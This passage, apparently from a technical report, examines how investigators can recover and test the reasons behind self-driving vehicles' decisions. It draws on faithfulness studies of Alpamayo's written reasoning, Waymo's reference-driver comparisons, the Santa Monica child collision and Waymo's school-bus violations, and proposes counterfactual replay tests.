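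The results for written reasoning are mixed. *Counterfactual VLA* describes a model that drafts a manoeuvre, reasons about where it would lead and corrects it before producing the path, which improved path accuracy by up to 17.6%. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) found that, without the text, planning got slightly better in the models Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA, and slightly worse in OneVL. These are all research results, and the effect on performance could be different in a commercial robotaxi. Still, they make it hard to defend an unreadable planner on the general ground that making it readable would harm performance too much.

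### Detections, maps and forecasts as extra outputs

One compromise is to train an end-to-end planner to output more than a path. Extra branches of the network produce a list of detected objects, a map of the lanes and a forecast of where each road user will go. During training, the developers add up the errors:

total error = path error + *a* × detection error + *b* × map error + *c* × forecast error,

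where *a*, *b* and *c* set the importance of each. A vehicle with such a planner can save a log that looks much like Uber's.

That log may or may not explain the vehicle's decisions, depending on how the developers connected the branches. Let *h* be the activations that all the branches share, and *D*(*h*) the readable list decoded from them.

| Input to the planner | What follows if the list omits Molly |
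|---|---|
| the list alone, *D*(*h*) | the planner could not have reacted to her |
| the shared activations alone, *h* | the planner may have reacted to her anyway |
| both, *h* and *D*(*h*) | either is possible, and only a test can tell |

A planner that receives only the list depends on it just as a planner in a modular system would, and its log can explain as much. If the planner receives only the activations, the list has no effect on its decisions, and developers could delete the list from the finished vehicle without changing how it drives.

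Some designs fall between these cases because the planner receives each object's vector before a decoder turns it into words and positions. Object 17 might be a row of 256 numbers that the decoder labels "post", while the planner brakes because other information in the same numbers resembles a person. The log would then contain a wrong label that had no effect on the vehicle. The decoder can also label an object correctly while the planner uses the numbers badly.

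A side branch still has some value. Training on detection errors pushes the shared activations to contain objects' positions and classes, and the vehicle can save the branch's output during the drive, so investigators do not have to train a probe later. As evidence of what caused the plan, the output has the same weakness as a probe's. Reading the code can sometimes rule it out as a cause, since an output with no connection to the planner cannot have influenced the plan, but finding a connection shows only that it could have.

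### A planner that decides through named concepts

CW-Net goes further by passing everything that reaches the last stage of its planner through a few named concepts. The underlying planner is part of a modular system and receives an object list from perception. It chooses among 146 candidate paths, 143 from a rule-based generator and three from a network that predicts movement. For each path *i*, an encoder combines the path with the scene into a vector *z*ᵢ. A reward layer then scores how closely the path resembles human driving, which the planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving, and the planner selects the path with the highest score.

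The researchers replaced the reward layer with a concept classifier *C* and a new reward layer *R*′, so that the score became

*r*ᵢ = *R*′(*C*(*z*ᵢ)).

They trained only these two parts of the network. Half of the training error came from wrong concept labels and half from departures from the old planner's choice. One version used eight concepts and the other ten. The concepts included "stop", "slow", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to another vehicle" (within 3 metres).

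The paper calls these explanations causally faithful because the reward layer has no other input. Momchil Tomov, an engineer at Motional, the robotaxi company that developed CW-Net with MIT, makes a stronger claim. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), he writes that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered the braking and the system can show people which one.

That is true of the numbers, but their names are less reliable. On held-out data, the classifier's average precision was 23%, so most of its positive labels were wrong. Its F1 score averaged 0.31, with 0.82 for "slow" and almost zero for "close to cyclist". Yet the vehicle drove about as well as before. Many of the 146 paths must also have the same correct labels, such as "straight" and "slow", even when one passes half a metre closer to a pedestrian. To rank these paths, the reward layer needs small differences in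 the concept numbers, and those differences probably carry information that the names do not describe. A display reading "slow, 82%" could therefore mislead the reader even if it accurately showed the number used in the calculation.

The private-track trials had mixed value as tests of cause. The driver blamed one phantom stop on a traffic cone, but when the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with a nearly identical rise in "approaching stopped vehicle", which rules out the cone. Lowering the number for "approaching stopped vehicle" and recalculating the scores would test the explanation itself, and the design makes this easy. The stop near the pick-up zone is weaker evidence than it appears, because its explanation, "close to another vehicle", came from an alternative version in which the classifier ran as a side branch alongside the original reward layer. The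 paper acknowledges that this version may be less faithful.

A crash investigator could easily misread a test in which the perception software detected a cyclist and the car stopped every time. The car seemed to be stopping for the cyclist, but the reason "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. A later analysis found that the engineers had not configured the planner to receive data about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system had applied the brakes. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* presents this as a success for the method, and it did lead the safety driver to engage self-driving at lower speeds. The test also shows that an explanation of the planner's choice may not explain what the vehicle did.

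Most of the evidence concerns how well people understand the car. Nine of Motional's drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched replays of the three surprising events on the track. They chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do in a changed situation, then answered again with the explanation on screen. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 members of the public improved, though becoming more confident in a right answer also counted as improvement. No group answered the second time without the explanation, so part of the gain may have come from the second viewing.

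In a further study, a safety driver drove the car manually around Las Vegas with CW-Net running in the background, and 100 people watched selected replays. A control group saw figures about the car's motion in place of the concepts. For surprising events, the explanations helped viewers identify the planner's inputs (an effect of 1.29 standard deviations), give the reason for its behaviour (1.00) and predict what it would do next (0.61). They made no significant difference for unsurprising events.

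None of these people investigated a crash. A driver needs a rough idea of the car's behaviour within seconds, while an investigator has weeks and needs to know whether the explanation is true. For an investigator, the system's design matters more than the display. If the vehicle saved the concept numbers for all 146 paths, an investigator with the reward layer could reproduce the choice exactly, then change one number and see whether the vehicle would choose a different path. The answer would be coarse. The "pedestrian" concept, for example, shows that someone is near the car, but not where she is or which way she is walking.

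### Putting the reasons into words

A system can give detailed reasons in sentences. The first captioned driving datasets paired videos of people driving with sentences that annotators wrote afterwards, such as "the car slows because the light is red". The annotators had to guess the driver's reason from the video, so a network trained on their sentences learned what a sensible onlooker would write. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) mentions later models that combine language and driving, including DriveVLM, which separates describing the scene from planning, and EMMA, which uses Google's Gemini model end to end.

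Nvidia took more care over causes in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced the "chain of causation", a short text that links a driving decision to the factors behind it. The developers labelled recordings automatically, with people involved, and Mayumu and colleagues put the number of labels at 700,000. The developers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs, to align the text with the planned path. According to the paper, this ensures that the reasoning is consistent with the driving. Nvidia promotes the explanations from a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, as an improvement for safety auditing.

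Rewarding a network for consistency between its text and its planned path doesn't ensure that the text influences the path. If the images alone lead the network both to write "slow for the pedestrian" and to plan a slower path, the two will agree, but deleting the sentence wouldn't change the path. Agreement also doesn't show that the stated reason is the real one, because "slow for the parked van" would be just as consistent with a path that slows down.

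In the architecture described in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the vehicle's path can bypass the reasoning text, even though the text is generated first. The language part processes the camera images, the vehicle's past motion and a text instruction, then generates the reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It stores intermediate results for every token. A second part, the action expert, turns random noise into a path, and at each layer it can draw on the stored results for the images, the motion, the instruction and the reasoning.

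The training objective for the path doesn't prevent this either. Developers mix a recorded manoeuvre *a* with noise ε,

*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)ε + *ta*,

where *t* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded manoeuvre). The action expert learns to output the direction from noise to manoeuvre, *a* − ε. It gets full credit for the right direction whether it used the reasoning or went straight to the images.

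### The faithfulness study of Alpamayo-R1

Mayumu and colleagues tested the 10-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo-R1 on 100 driving clips from Nvidia's public dataset. They ran the model on each clip three times with different random seeds, which gave 300 pairs of text and path. Software searched each text for keywords in ten object categories and ten action categories.

Their score for objects compares the text with automatic labels of what was on the road within half a second of the prediction. If *E* is the set of objects in the text, *S* the set in the scene and *S*ᵣ those in the scene that count as relevant by position, then

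entity fidelity = |*E* ∩ *S*| / |*E* ∪ *S*ᵣ|.

One score falls if the text mentions something absent or omits something relevant. The other, for actions, is 1 if the path matches the text and 0 if not. "Stop" requires a final speed below 0.5 metres per second, and a turn requires a sideways movement of more than a metre in the right direction. Deceleration has a threshold of 1.0, which the paper gives in metres per second squared although it applies to a change in speed. Overall fidelity is the average of the two scores.

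| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entity fidelity | 35.3% |
| Action fidelity | 49.6% |
| Overall fidelity | 42.5% |
| Texts mentioning something absent | 8.9% |
| Cases with an unmentioned pedestrian | 94 of 282 |
| Mean agreement between text and path | 48.3% |
| Cases with low agreement | 53.3% |

The fidelity scores cover the 282 runs with labelled objects, and the last two rows cover all 300 runs. The path always matched the action given in the text when that action was keeping the lane or nudging sideways. It matched 69.0% of the time when the action was "decelerate" and 62.1% of the time when it was "stop".

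The count of missed pedestrians is hard to interpret. A pedestrian counted as relevant anywhere within 30 metres ahead of or behind the vehicle and 15 metres to either side, which includes someone on the pavement behind the car who has no bearing on most decisions. The abstract refers to missed pedestrians in a third of pedestrian-relevant scenes, but the 94 cases are a third of the 282 runs with any labelled object. Each clip was run three times, so the 94 cases could come from as few as 32 clips.

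The formula also penalises texts for naming only the causes of a decision, as a chain of causation should. Suppose a car ahead brakes while another car drives alongside and a pedestrian stands on the pavement behind. A text that names only the car ahead, the true reason for slowing, scores one out of three. The labels cover only automobiles, people, trailers and trams, so they cannot confirm a text about a red light. More fundamentally, the score compares the text with the street, but if the planner ignored a pedestrian, a text that leaves her out may be a faithful account of a bad decision.

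Comparing the text with the path is closer to what an investigator needs, but it has problems too. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second and braking gently at 2 metres per second squared takes 7.5 seconds to stop. The successor model's planned paths cover only 6.4 seconds. If Alpamayo-R1's paths are as short, they would end before such a vehicle stopped, and the test would mark some correct statements about stopping as failures. The totals are also hard to reconcile. The study counts 78 mismatches, 26% of the 300 runs, but classes 53.3% of runs as having low agreement. All four rates it reports for individual actions are above the 48.3% average, so some other actions, or texts in which the software recognised no action, must have pulled the average down. The paper doesn't explain which. Action fidelity uses nearly the same comparison, so the two headline figures are not independent.

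The researchers also blurred the front-camera images and covered 10% of their area. They classed 221 of 265 valid runs as faithful because both the text and the path changed. They classed another 38 as silent failures because the path changed and the text did not. Even without blurring, however, the text varied between seeds in 88 of the 100 clips. Without repeated runs on clean images for comparison, much of the change after blurring could be random variation, which undermines the faithful count as much as the silent-failure count.

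The study's theoretical condition for perfect faithfulness is *I*(*R*; *T* | *X*) ≈ 0, meaning that once the scene *X* is known, the reasoning *R* adds almost no information about the path *T*. Purely decorative text would meet that condition. If the text did influence the path, different texts for the same scene would tend to lead to different paths, so knowing the text would help predict the path. The scores in the table don't depend on this formula, but it shows how easily the meaning of "faithful" can shift.

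A better method for scoring agreement would include human checks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether text and action were consistent, and validated its judgements against those of human annotators. Mayumu and colleagues report no such check on their keywords. Their study is good evidence that Alpamayo-R1's text varies from run to run and sometimes describes a manoeuvre the path does not contain, but the 42.5% does not measure how often the explanations named the true cause.

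### Whether the words steer the vehicle

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) report a finding that appears to support the developers. They disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor input in 1,996 scenarios. The path moved by 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. An unchanged explanation is therefore some evidence that the path has not moved far. But the difference does not show that the explanation influences the path, because a severe disturbance would alter both even if neither influenced the other.

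Changing only the words is a better test. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The paths were nearly identical whenever the model still had either its images or its record of past motion. The text had no measurable effect on Alpamayo 1.5 even with both removed, and it had a small effect on another model, OpenREAD, once the images were removed. Inserted sentences may be unlike anything the model would write in that scene, and it might ignore them for that reason. Masking the model's own reasoning avoids this objection, and *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* found that masking made little difference to the planning of Alpamayo 1.5 or Alpamayo 2.

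The newer version does not clearly link recognition and action more closely. In simulated emergencies, *ReactBench-AD* (2026) found that Alpamayo 1.5 recognised a pedestrian standing in the lane in 60% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 56%, but in the two-second condition the measured safety improvement was 35.7 percentage points for the older model and 15.9 for the newer one. An entry showing that the model had recognised Molly would be a poor guide to how much it had done to avoid her.

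Some models act in line with their written reasoning. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that the ORION model's actions matched its text in 96.5% of cases when the text called for acceleration and 85.7% when it called for slowing, while the Alpamayo models maintained their speed whatever the text called for. But ORION's text was much less accurate about the street. In pedestrian scenes, it mentioned things that were not there at a rate of 60 to 72%, compared with 3 to 21% for Alpamayo. Investigators would therefore learn more about why the vehicle acted from ORION's text, but Alpamayo's would be a better guide to what was on the road.

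Developers could try to strengthen the link between the written reasoning and the driving. *Counterfactual VLA* uses the corrected manoeuvre to guide the path, so the reasoning at least has a role in planning. Others use monitors to check whether the text and path agree while the vehicle drives. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) assembled 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5, in scenes reconstructed from real drives, for developing and testing such monitors. A monitor can detect when a vehicle outputs "stop" and keeps driving, but not when it stops for a reason other than the one in the text.

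### A logged sentence after a crash

Suppose a vehicle has hit Molly, and its log contains the sentence "slow for the pedestrian entering from the right", timestamped two seconds before impact. This is useful evidence that some part of the model had detected her. If the camera images show her at that moment, the company would find it hard to argue that its software could not have detected her. The images are essential for checking the log, because even Alpamayo sometimes mentions things that are not there.

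The investigator has to check the logged path to see whether the vehicle tried to slow down, because the sentence does not show this. If the path kept a constant speed, the contradiction is probably the most valuable thing in the log, since engineers then know to examine the connection between the language and the path. If the path did slow, the sentence gives a possible reason that still needs a counterfactual test. The sentence deserves more weight if the developer has already shown, by swapping sentences in that version of the model, that the path changes to match them. The published evidence does not justify giving Alpamayo's sentences that weight.

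Failing to mention an object is weaker evidence about what the software detected than mentioning it. VLADriveBench found that Alpamayo-R1 mentioned stopped cars outside its path almost every time at long range, but only 56.9% of the time at medium range, as they moved to the edge of the view and stopped being relevant. Even if the model never mentioned a car that was absent, at medium range it would be only about 2.3 times as likely to omit a mention when no car was there as when one was. A log that never mentions Molly is therefore weak evidence that the software failed to detect her, unless she was so clearly in the way that the model would nearly always have mentioned her.

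The explanation must also be the one the vehicle produced on the road. Alpamayo-R1 gave different explanations for the same clip in 88% of cases when only the random seed changed, so running the same software on the same images later cannot be relied on to reproduce the original. With some designs, the original may not exist. *Counterfactual VLA* reasons about alternatives only in scenes that the model classes as difficult, so if it wrongly classed a crash scene as easy, the log could contain no such reasoning.

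## The view that conduct can be judged without recovering reasons

Logs, probes and written reasoning are all ways of finding out why a vehicle acted, but for some purposes nobody may need to know. When a human driver hits a pedestrian, a civil court usually asks whether a reasonably careful driver would have done the same, based on speeds, distances and sightlines. The driver can give an account, but nobody can check it against their brain, and a driver who says "I looked" may sincerely believe it and be wrong.

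Traffic offences can often be judged from conduct alone. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) cites the Texas rule on school buses, under which drivers commit an offence if they fail to stop for a stopped bus showing its stop signals, or if they stop and then move off too soon. The driver's reason is not part of the rule, so a camera on the bus's stop arm can record everything the rule covers.

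Judging conduct without recovering reasons works equally well for a modular system and an end-to-end policy, and an outside record can supply much of the evidence. To judge a collision this way, however, someone has to decide what a careful driver would have done.

### How a reference driver works

A reference-driver model simulates a human driver in the vehicle's place. Engineers reconstruct the scene up to the moment when only urgent action can prevent a collision, let the simulated driver react, and compare the result with what the vehicle did. Waymo has used a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"). In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe NIEON as an always-attentive driver that does not exist in the human population.

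The model first needs a response time. People react faster to some hazards than to others, so NIEON has no fixed value. For each type of scenario, Waymo's engineers define what a driver would expect at first (a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, say) and the surprising alternative (she will cross). An annotator marks the time *T*₁ when evidence of the alternative begins and the time *T*₂ when it ends. A statistical model fitted to human crashes and near-crashes then predicts the response time from the interval between them. In its simplest form, this would be

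response time = *a* + *b* × (*T*₂ − *T*₁),

so a hazard that develops slowly gets a slower response. NIEON uses a single estimate and ignores the spread among human drivers.

NIEON then brakes. Its deceleration rises by 30 metres per second squared every second until it reaches 8.3 metres per second squared, which takes 0.28 seconds. It can also swerve while braking, as long as it stays on the road and hits no fixed object. The simulation then produces either a miss or a collision at a certain speed.

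Suppose Molly steps out 15 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second. With NIEON's braking profile, the vehicle needs 7.4 metres to stop once braking begins. If the response time is half a second, it stops 2.6 metres short of her, but if the response time is a full second, it hits her at 6.3 metres per second (23 km/h). As in the Cruise crash, whether a human would have hit the pedestrian depends heavily on the response time assumed.

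Scanlon and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, tested the company's software against NIEON on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers then replaced one of the original drivers with a simulation of Waymo's system. In 16 simulations, excluding those where another car hit it from behind, the simulated Waymo vehicle had to brake or steer urgently because someone else moved unexpectedly. Waymo's software prevented 12 of those collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93% with Waymo's software and by 84% with NIEON.

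A difference of two collisions is small. The paper also reports that Waymo's software resulted in a lower injury risk than NIEON in every case, but the two must have tied in at least six cases where both prevented the collision, so this can only mean that the risk with Waymo's software was never higher. Waymo supplied the software, the simulator and the standard, but some of its choices made the test harder for its own system, such as assuming unusually slow computing in every module at once.

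The most important assumption is that NIEON starts with the tested vehicle's speed, and any caution the vehicle has already shown, when the hazard appears. The comparison can therefore show whether the vehicle reacted as well as an attentive human from that point on, but not whether a careful human would have approached more slowly.

The standard also depends on a constant in the response-time model, which Waymo changes to make the test stricter or more lenient, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Waymo uses a larger constant for conflicts with vehicles than for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so its software has to match a quicker driver when the other person is unprotected. This policy is sensible, but a court or regulator might choose a different value.

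In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD, short for "Reference Driver". It is based on work by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), four of whom are at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology. ReD continually updates its predictions of what other road users will do, chooses between braking and swerving, and needs no human annotation. It can also slow down before a conflict arises, which NIEON cannot do independently of the vehicle under test. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academic researchers can change the assumptions and see how the result changes.

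### The Santa Monica crash

Waymo publicly used such a comparison after one of its robotaxis hit a child. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She crossed the road quickly between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. An unoccupied Waymo travelling in the opposite direction at 17 mph braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

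The NTSB had video from a school surveillance camera as well as from the vehicle, so it has an outside record of the girl's movements. Its preliminary account does not include a speed at impact. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo said the vehicle detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement came before ReD's release, so the model was presumably NIEON.

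Under the published braking profile, NIEON must brake for about 0.3 seconds, over the last 2.1 metres before contact, to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The vehicle must brake over the last 4.1 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. At 17 mph (7.6 metres per second), the extra 2 metres take about a quarter of a second to cover. If the two brake alike, the whole advantage Waymo claims comes from starting to brake a quarter of a second sooner. That would be a real benefit to the child, but the advantage would disappear if the reference driver reacted slightly faster.

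| Input to the comparison | What outsiders have to check it with |
|---|---|
| Speed before braking (17 mph) | NTSB gives the same figure, and the school video may allow a separate estimate |
| Speed at impact (under 6 mph) | Waymo's statement only, until NTSB publishes its own figure |
| When the girl became visible | the school video for her movements, the vehicle's cameras for its view of her |
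| The human's response time | nothing in the statement Blad quotes |
| The human's braking | NIEON's published profile, if Waymo used it unchanged |

The speed before braking matters more than the comparison suggests. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of a vehicle's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced the square by 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a vehicle that began at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her, provided the real impact speed was no higher than 8 mph. Waymo's simulated human also started at 17 mph, so the comparison could not show the effect of a lower starting speed.

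The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mph zone. The published figures do not show that the vehicle broke the lower limit, because it could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 by accelerating gently over the next 8 metres. But staying within the legal limit would not establish that its speed was careful.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, is investigating whether a Waymo robotaxi that struck a child near a school had shown appropriate caution. The agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful human might well have driven past those vehicles at 10 mph. Investigators could test whether the robotaxi was cautious enough without knowing the software's reasons,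 by comparing it with a reference driver that chooses its own approach speed.

### Repairing the fault

The strongest argument against judging only conduct is that engineers cannot reliably repair a fault without knowing its cause. A human driver who gets a ticket can become more careful without anyone identifying what went wrong in their brain, but an automated driving system repeats the same behaviour in every vehicle that runs it until someone changes the software. In the Tempe crash, a verdict that Uber's system should have braked earlier would have been correct, but engineers could not have learned from it that they needed to stop the software from discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions.

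A company can limit the danger before it understands the fault. According to its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo restricted its vehicles' freeway driving in 2026, after events around construction zones, until it could identify and address the root causes. The vehicles' poor conduct was enough to justify the restriction. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

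NHTSA also wants to know the causes, even when a bus camera has already established the violation. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to provide video of each school-bus incident, with synchronised renderings of the paths the vehicle planned and those it predicted for others. Waymo also had to explain briefly each decision that led to a possible violation, and to provide further views of perception and planning if the video did not make the behaviour clear. The school-bus case shows why such explanations matter and how hard it is to tell whether one is complete.

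### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The Waymo crossed in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the date. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports of the incident (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

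Reports from Austin, Texas, soon outnumbered those from Atlanta. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf on 24 November about 19 incidents that the city's school district had documented. She asked whether the company had fixed the software and whether it would stop driving while children were travelling, as the district had requested.

Waymo had already found a cause, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The software had long included features to stop a robotaxi from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A 20 August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a robotaxi correctly yielding to a school bus could decide that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. Waymo identified the behaviour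 in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

This is a good explanation by the standards of the Tempe log. It identifies a change, describes how that change led to the violations, and accounts for their timing. It also explains why, in some incidents, the vehicle stopped and then moved off while the signals were still active. Waymo reported 12 citations related to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers in these situations.

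Austin's school district said the violations had continued. Five occurred after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured the district about its software updates. These are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout only began that day and some vehicles did not receive the update for another 12 days. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* repeats a CBS News report that the district had announced a 20th citation as of 1 December. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents.

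NTSB has published a preliminary account of one of the later incidents, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo robotaxi travelling towards a stopped school bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the other direction. The robotaxi sent remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car drove past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The robotaxi passed the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed.

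On camera, this incident looks like the violations Waymo had explained in December, because the robotaxi stopped and then drove on too early. But NTSB's account suggests a different cause, since the vehicle moved after a human agent gave it a wrong answer. Removing the software's tendency to avoid blocking the bus would not have helped. Waymo would have had to change the question put to the agent, what the agent could see, the agent's training, or the rule that let an agent release the vehicle. NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer.

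The incident also shows that average drivers can be a low standard for comparison. Five human drivers passed the same bus illegally. Waymo's vehicles could break this law less often than the people around them and still do far worse than a careful driver, who stops and waits.

The NTSB began its own investigation on 23 January. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company should stop operating if there is proof that its software keeps doing things that would be moving violations for a human driver. Waymo had refused the district's request to stay off the roads during school-bus hours. Staying off the roads would have prevented violations during those hours whatever their cause, but it would not have fixed the software. Audacy reports that another Waymo illegally passed an Austin school bus on 25 March.

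On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, and that it will try to identify the causes of the later reports. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In mid-November the query was still open, and NHTSA had not found that the repair had failed.

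### What the later violations say about the explanation

A repair can test the explanation it was based on. If the concern about blocking buses caused all the violations and the update removed that concern, the violations should have stopped after 17 November. They continued, so at least one of those assumptions is false. The explanation may have been wrong, it may have covered only some of the violations, or it may have been right about all of them and the repair did not fully work.

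The more likely further violations were if the explanation was correct, the less they should lower an investigator's confidence in it. Suppose the investigator was initially 80% sure that Waymo had found the main cause. Suppose also that the probability of further violations was 0.2 if Waymo had found it (because of an incomplete repair or a minor second cause) and 0.9 if it had not. Confidence should then fall to (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 47%. If minor second causes are common in this kind of software, the first probability should be higher and the fall smaller.

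There were signs of other causes from the start. Austin counted 20 citations by 1 December, but Waymo linked only 12 to the behaviour in its recall. According to the recall report, engineers found the behaviour while studying "increased rates" of robotaxis passing school buses, which suggests that some had done so before the August release. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, although her article does not give the date of each one. The December explanation may therefore have been correct for only 12 cases.

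NHTSA's statement that most of the violations came after the software fix does not show that they became more frequent. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is marked confidential in the agency's filing, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The August release was in broad use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If there had been ten violations a week in that period and then four a week over 25 weeks of school, 90 would have come before the fix was complete and 100 after, even though the weekly number had fallen by 60%.

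Waymo's own figure has a similar weakness, because a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to a citation. The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but violations may have continued. If a later software change did end them, its contents might show what the November fix had missed.

Investigators need to sort the later incidents by cause, which the bus cameras cannot do for them. Waymo's logs might.

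| What the log of a later incident contains | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| the software decided it was blocking the bus, then moved | the explanation was right but the repair was incomplete |
| a remote agent said the signals were inactive | a separate cause, outside the driving software |
| the software never registered active signals | a separate fault in perception |
| none of these | a cause that nobody has yet identified |

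Waymo could test the explanation more directly by replaying the original 12 cases in the August software with only the rule about blocking priority vehicles switched off. If the vehicle stayed where it was each time, the explanation would be sound for those cases, whatever happened later. The November update could not isolate the rule's effect in this way because, like Uber's update after the Tempe crash, it made several changes at once.

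A repair can also work when the explanation is wrong. A rule that the vehicle must never move while a school bus has its signals on would prevent many violations, even if nobody knew why they had occurred. Defenders of judging by conduct could cite such a rule as proof that causes are unnecessary, but the rule works only if the system correctly determines whether the signals are on. In Austin on 12 January, the vehicle had already stopped and asked a person whether the signals were active. The rule cannot help if the system gets the wrong answer to that question.

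## Does the recovered account name what caused the action?

The kind of replay suggested for the school-bus incidents can test any account of a decision, whether it came from a log, a probe or a sentence the vehicle generated. If the account names the real cause, changing that cause in the replay should change the action.

### The replay-and-change test

The investigator starts by running the recorded sensor data through the exact software version that was in the vehicle. The replay has to reproduce both the logged world model and the logged action. If the vehicle braked at 4 metres per second squared but brakes at only 1 in the replay, the replay has not recreated the decision, and changing the replay will reveal little about the crash.

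Next, the investigator changes only the factor that the account names. To test "it braked for the pedestrian", the investigator removes the pedestrian from the data of every sensor that detected her. To test "it braked because the object list contained a pedestrian", the investigator keeps the sensor data and deletes the pedestrian's entry from the list. The two tests can give different results, for example if the planner uses a network's shared activations instead of the list.

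Any edit can disturb the software, so the investigator also makes control changes of a similar size. If removing the pedestrian means repainting 5,000 pixels, a control might repaint 5,000 pixels of pavement equally close to the vehicle's path. The effect of each change is

*E* = *ȳ*(original) − *ȳ*(changed),

where *ȳ* is the average output over repeated runs, such as the deceleration. With *n* runs of each version and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard error of *E* is √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/*n*).

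In an invented example, the original replays average 4.0 metres per second squared, the runs without the pedestrian average 0.6, and the runs with repainted pavement average 3.8. Removing the pedestrian lowers the average by 3.4, and repainting the pavement lowers it by 0.2. If each set has ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of each difference is about 0.13, so the pedestrian clearly mattered and repainting alone did very little.

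The account fails if the controls change the braking as much as removing the pedestrian does, or if the vehicle brakes harder without her. It also fails if removing her makes no difference that matters, except when the causes are redundant. The investigator should decide beforehand how large a difference matters (say, 0.5 metres per second squared) and make enough runs to detect it.

Feng and colleagues work through a case that includes most of these steps. LAV, an open-source driving system, stopped unnecessarily in a simulated roundabout. One of its networks estimates the probability that the car needs to brake for a traffic light or hazard, and the car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. A red truck ahead looked enough like a red light to raise the estimate to about 0.2. When the researchers removed the truck and changed nothing else, the car drove on. It also drove on when they kept the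 truck and raised the threshold to 0.5. Raising the maximum speed from 35 to 50 km/h, which served as a control, did not prevent the stop.

Their method accepts a change only if the car's path before the accident stays nearly the same. Without this condition, a change that kept the car from ever moving would count as preventing the accident.

The removal is good evidence that the truck caused the stop. The threshold result is harder to interpret, because a threshold of 0.5 would prevent braking at an estimate of 0.2 even when braking was justified. The result shows that the threshold was part of the causal chain, but not that 0.1 was the wrong setting. To show that, the researchers would have to check that the car still stops for real red lights at 0.5.

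### When either of two causes is enough

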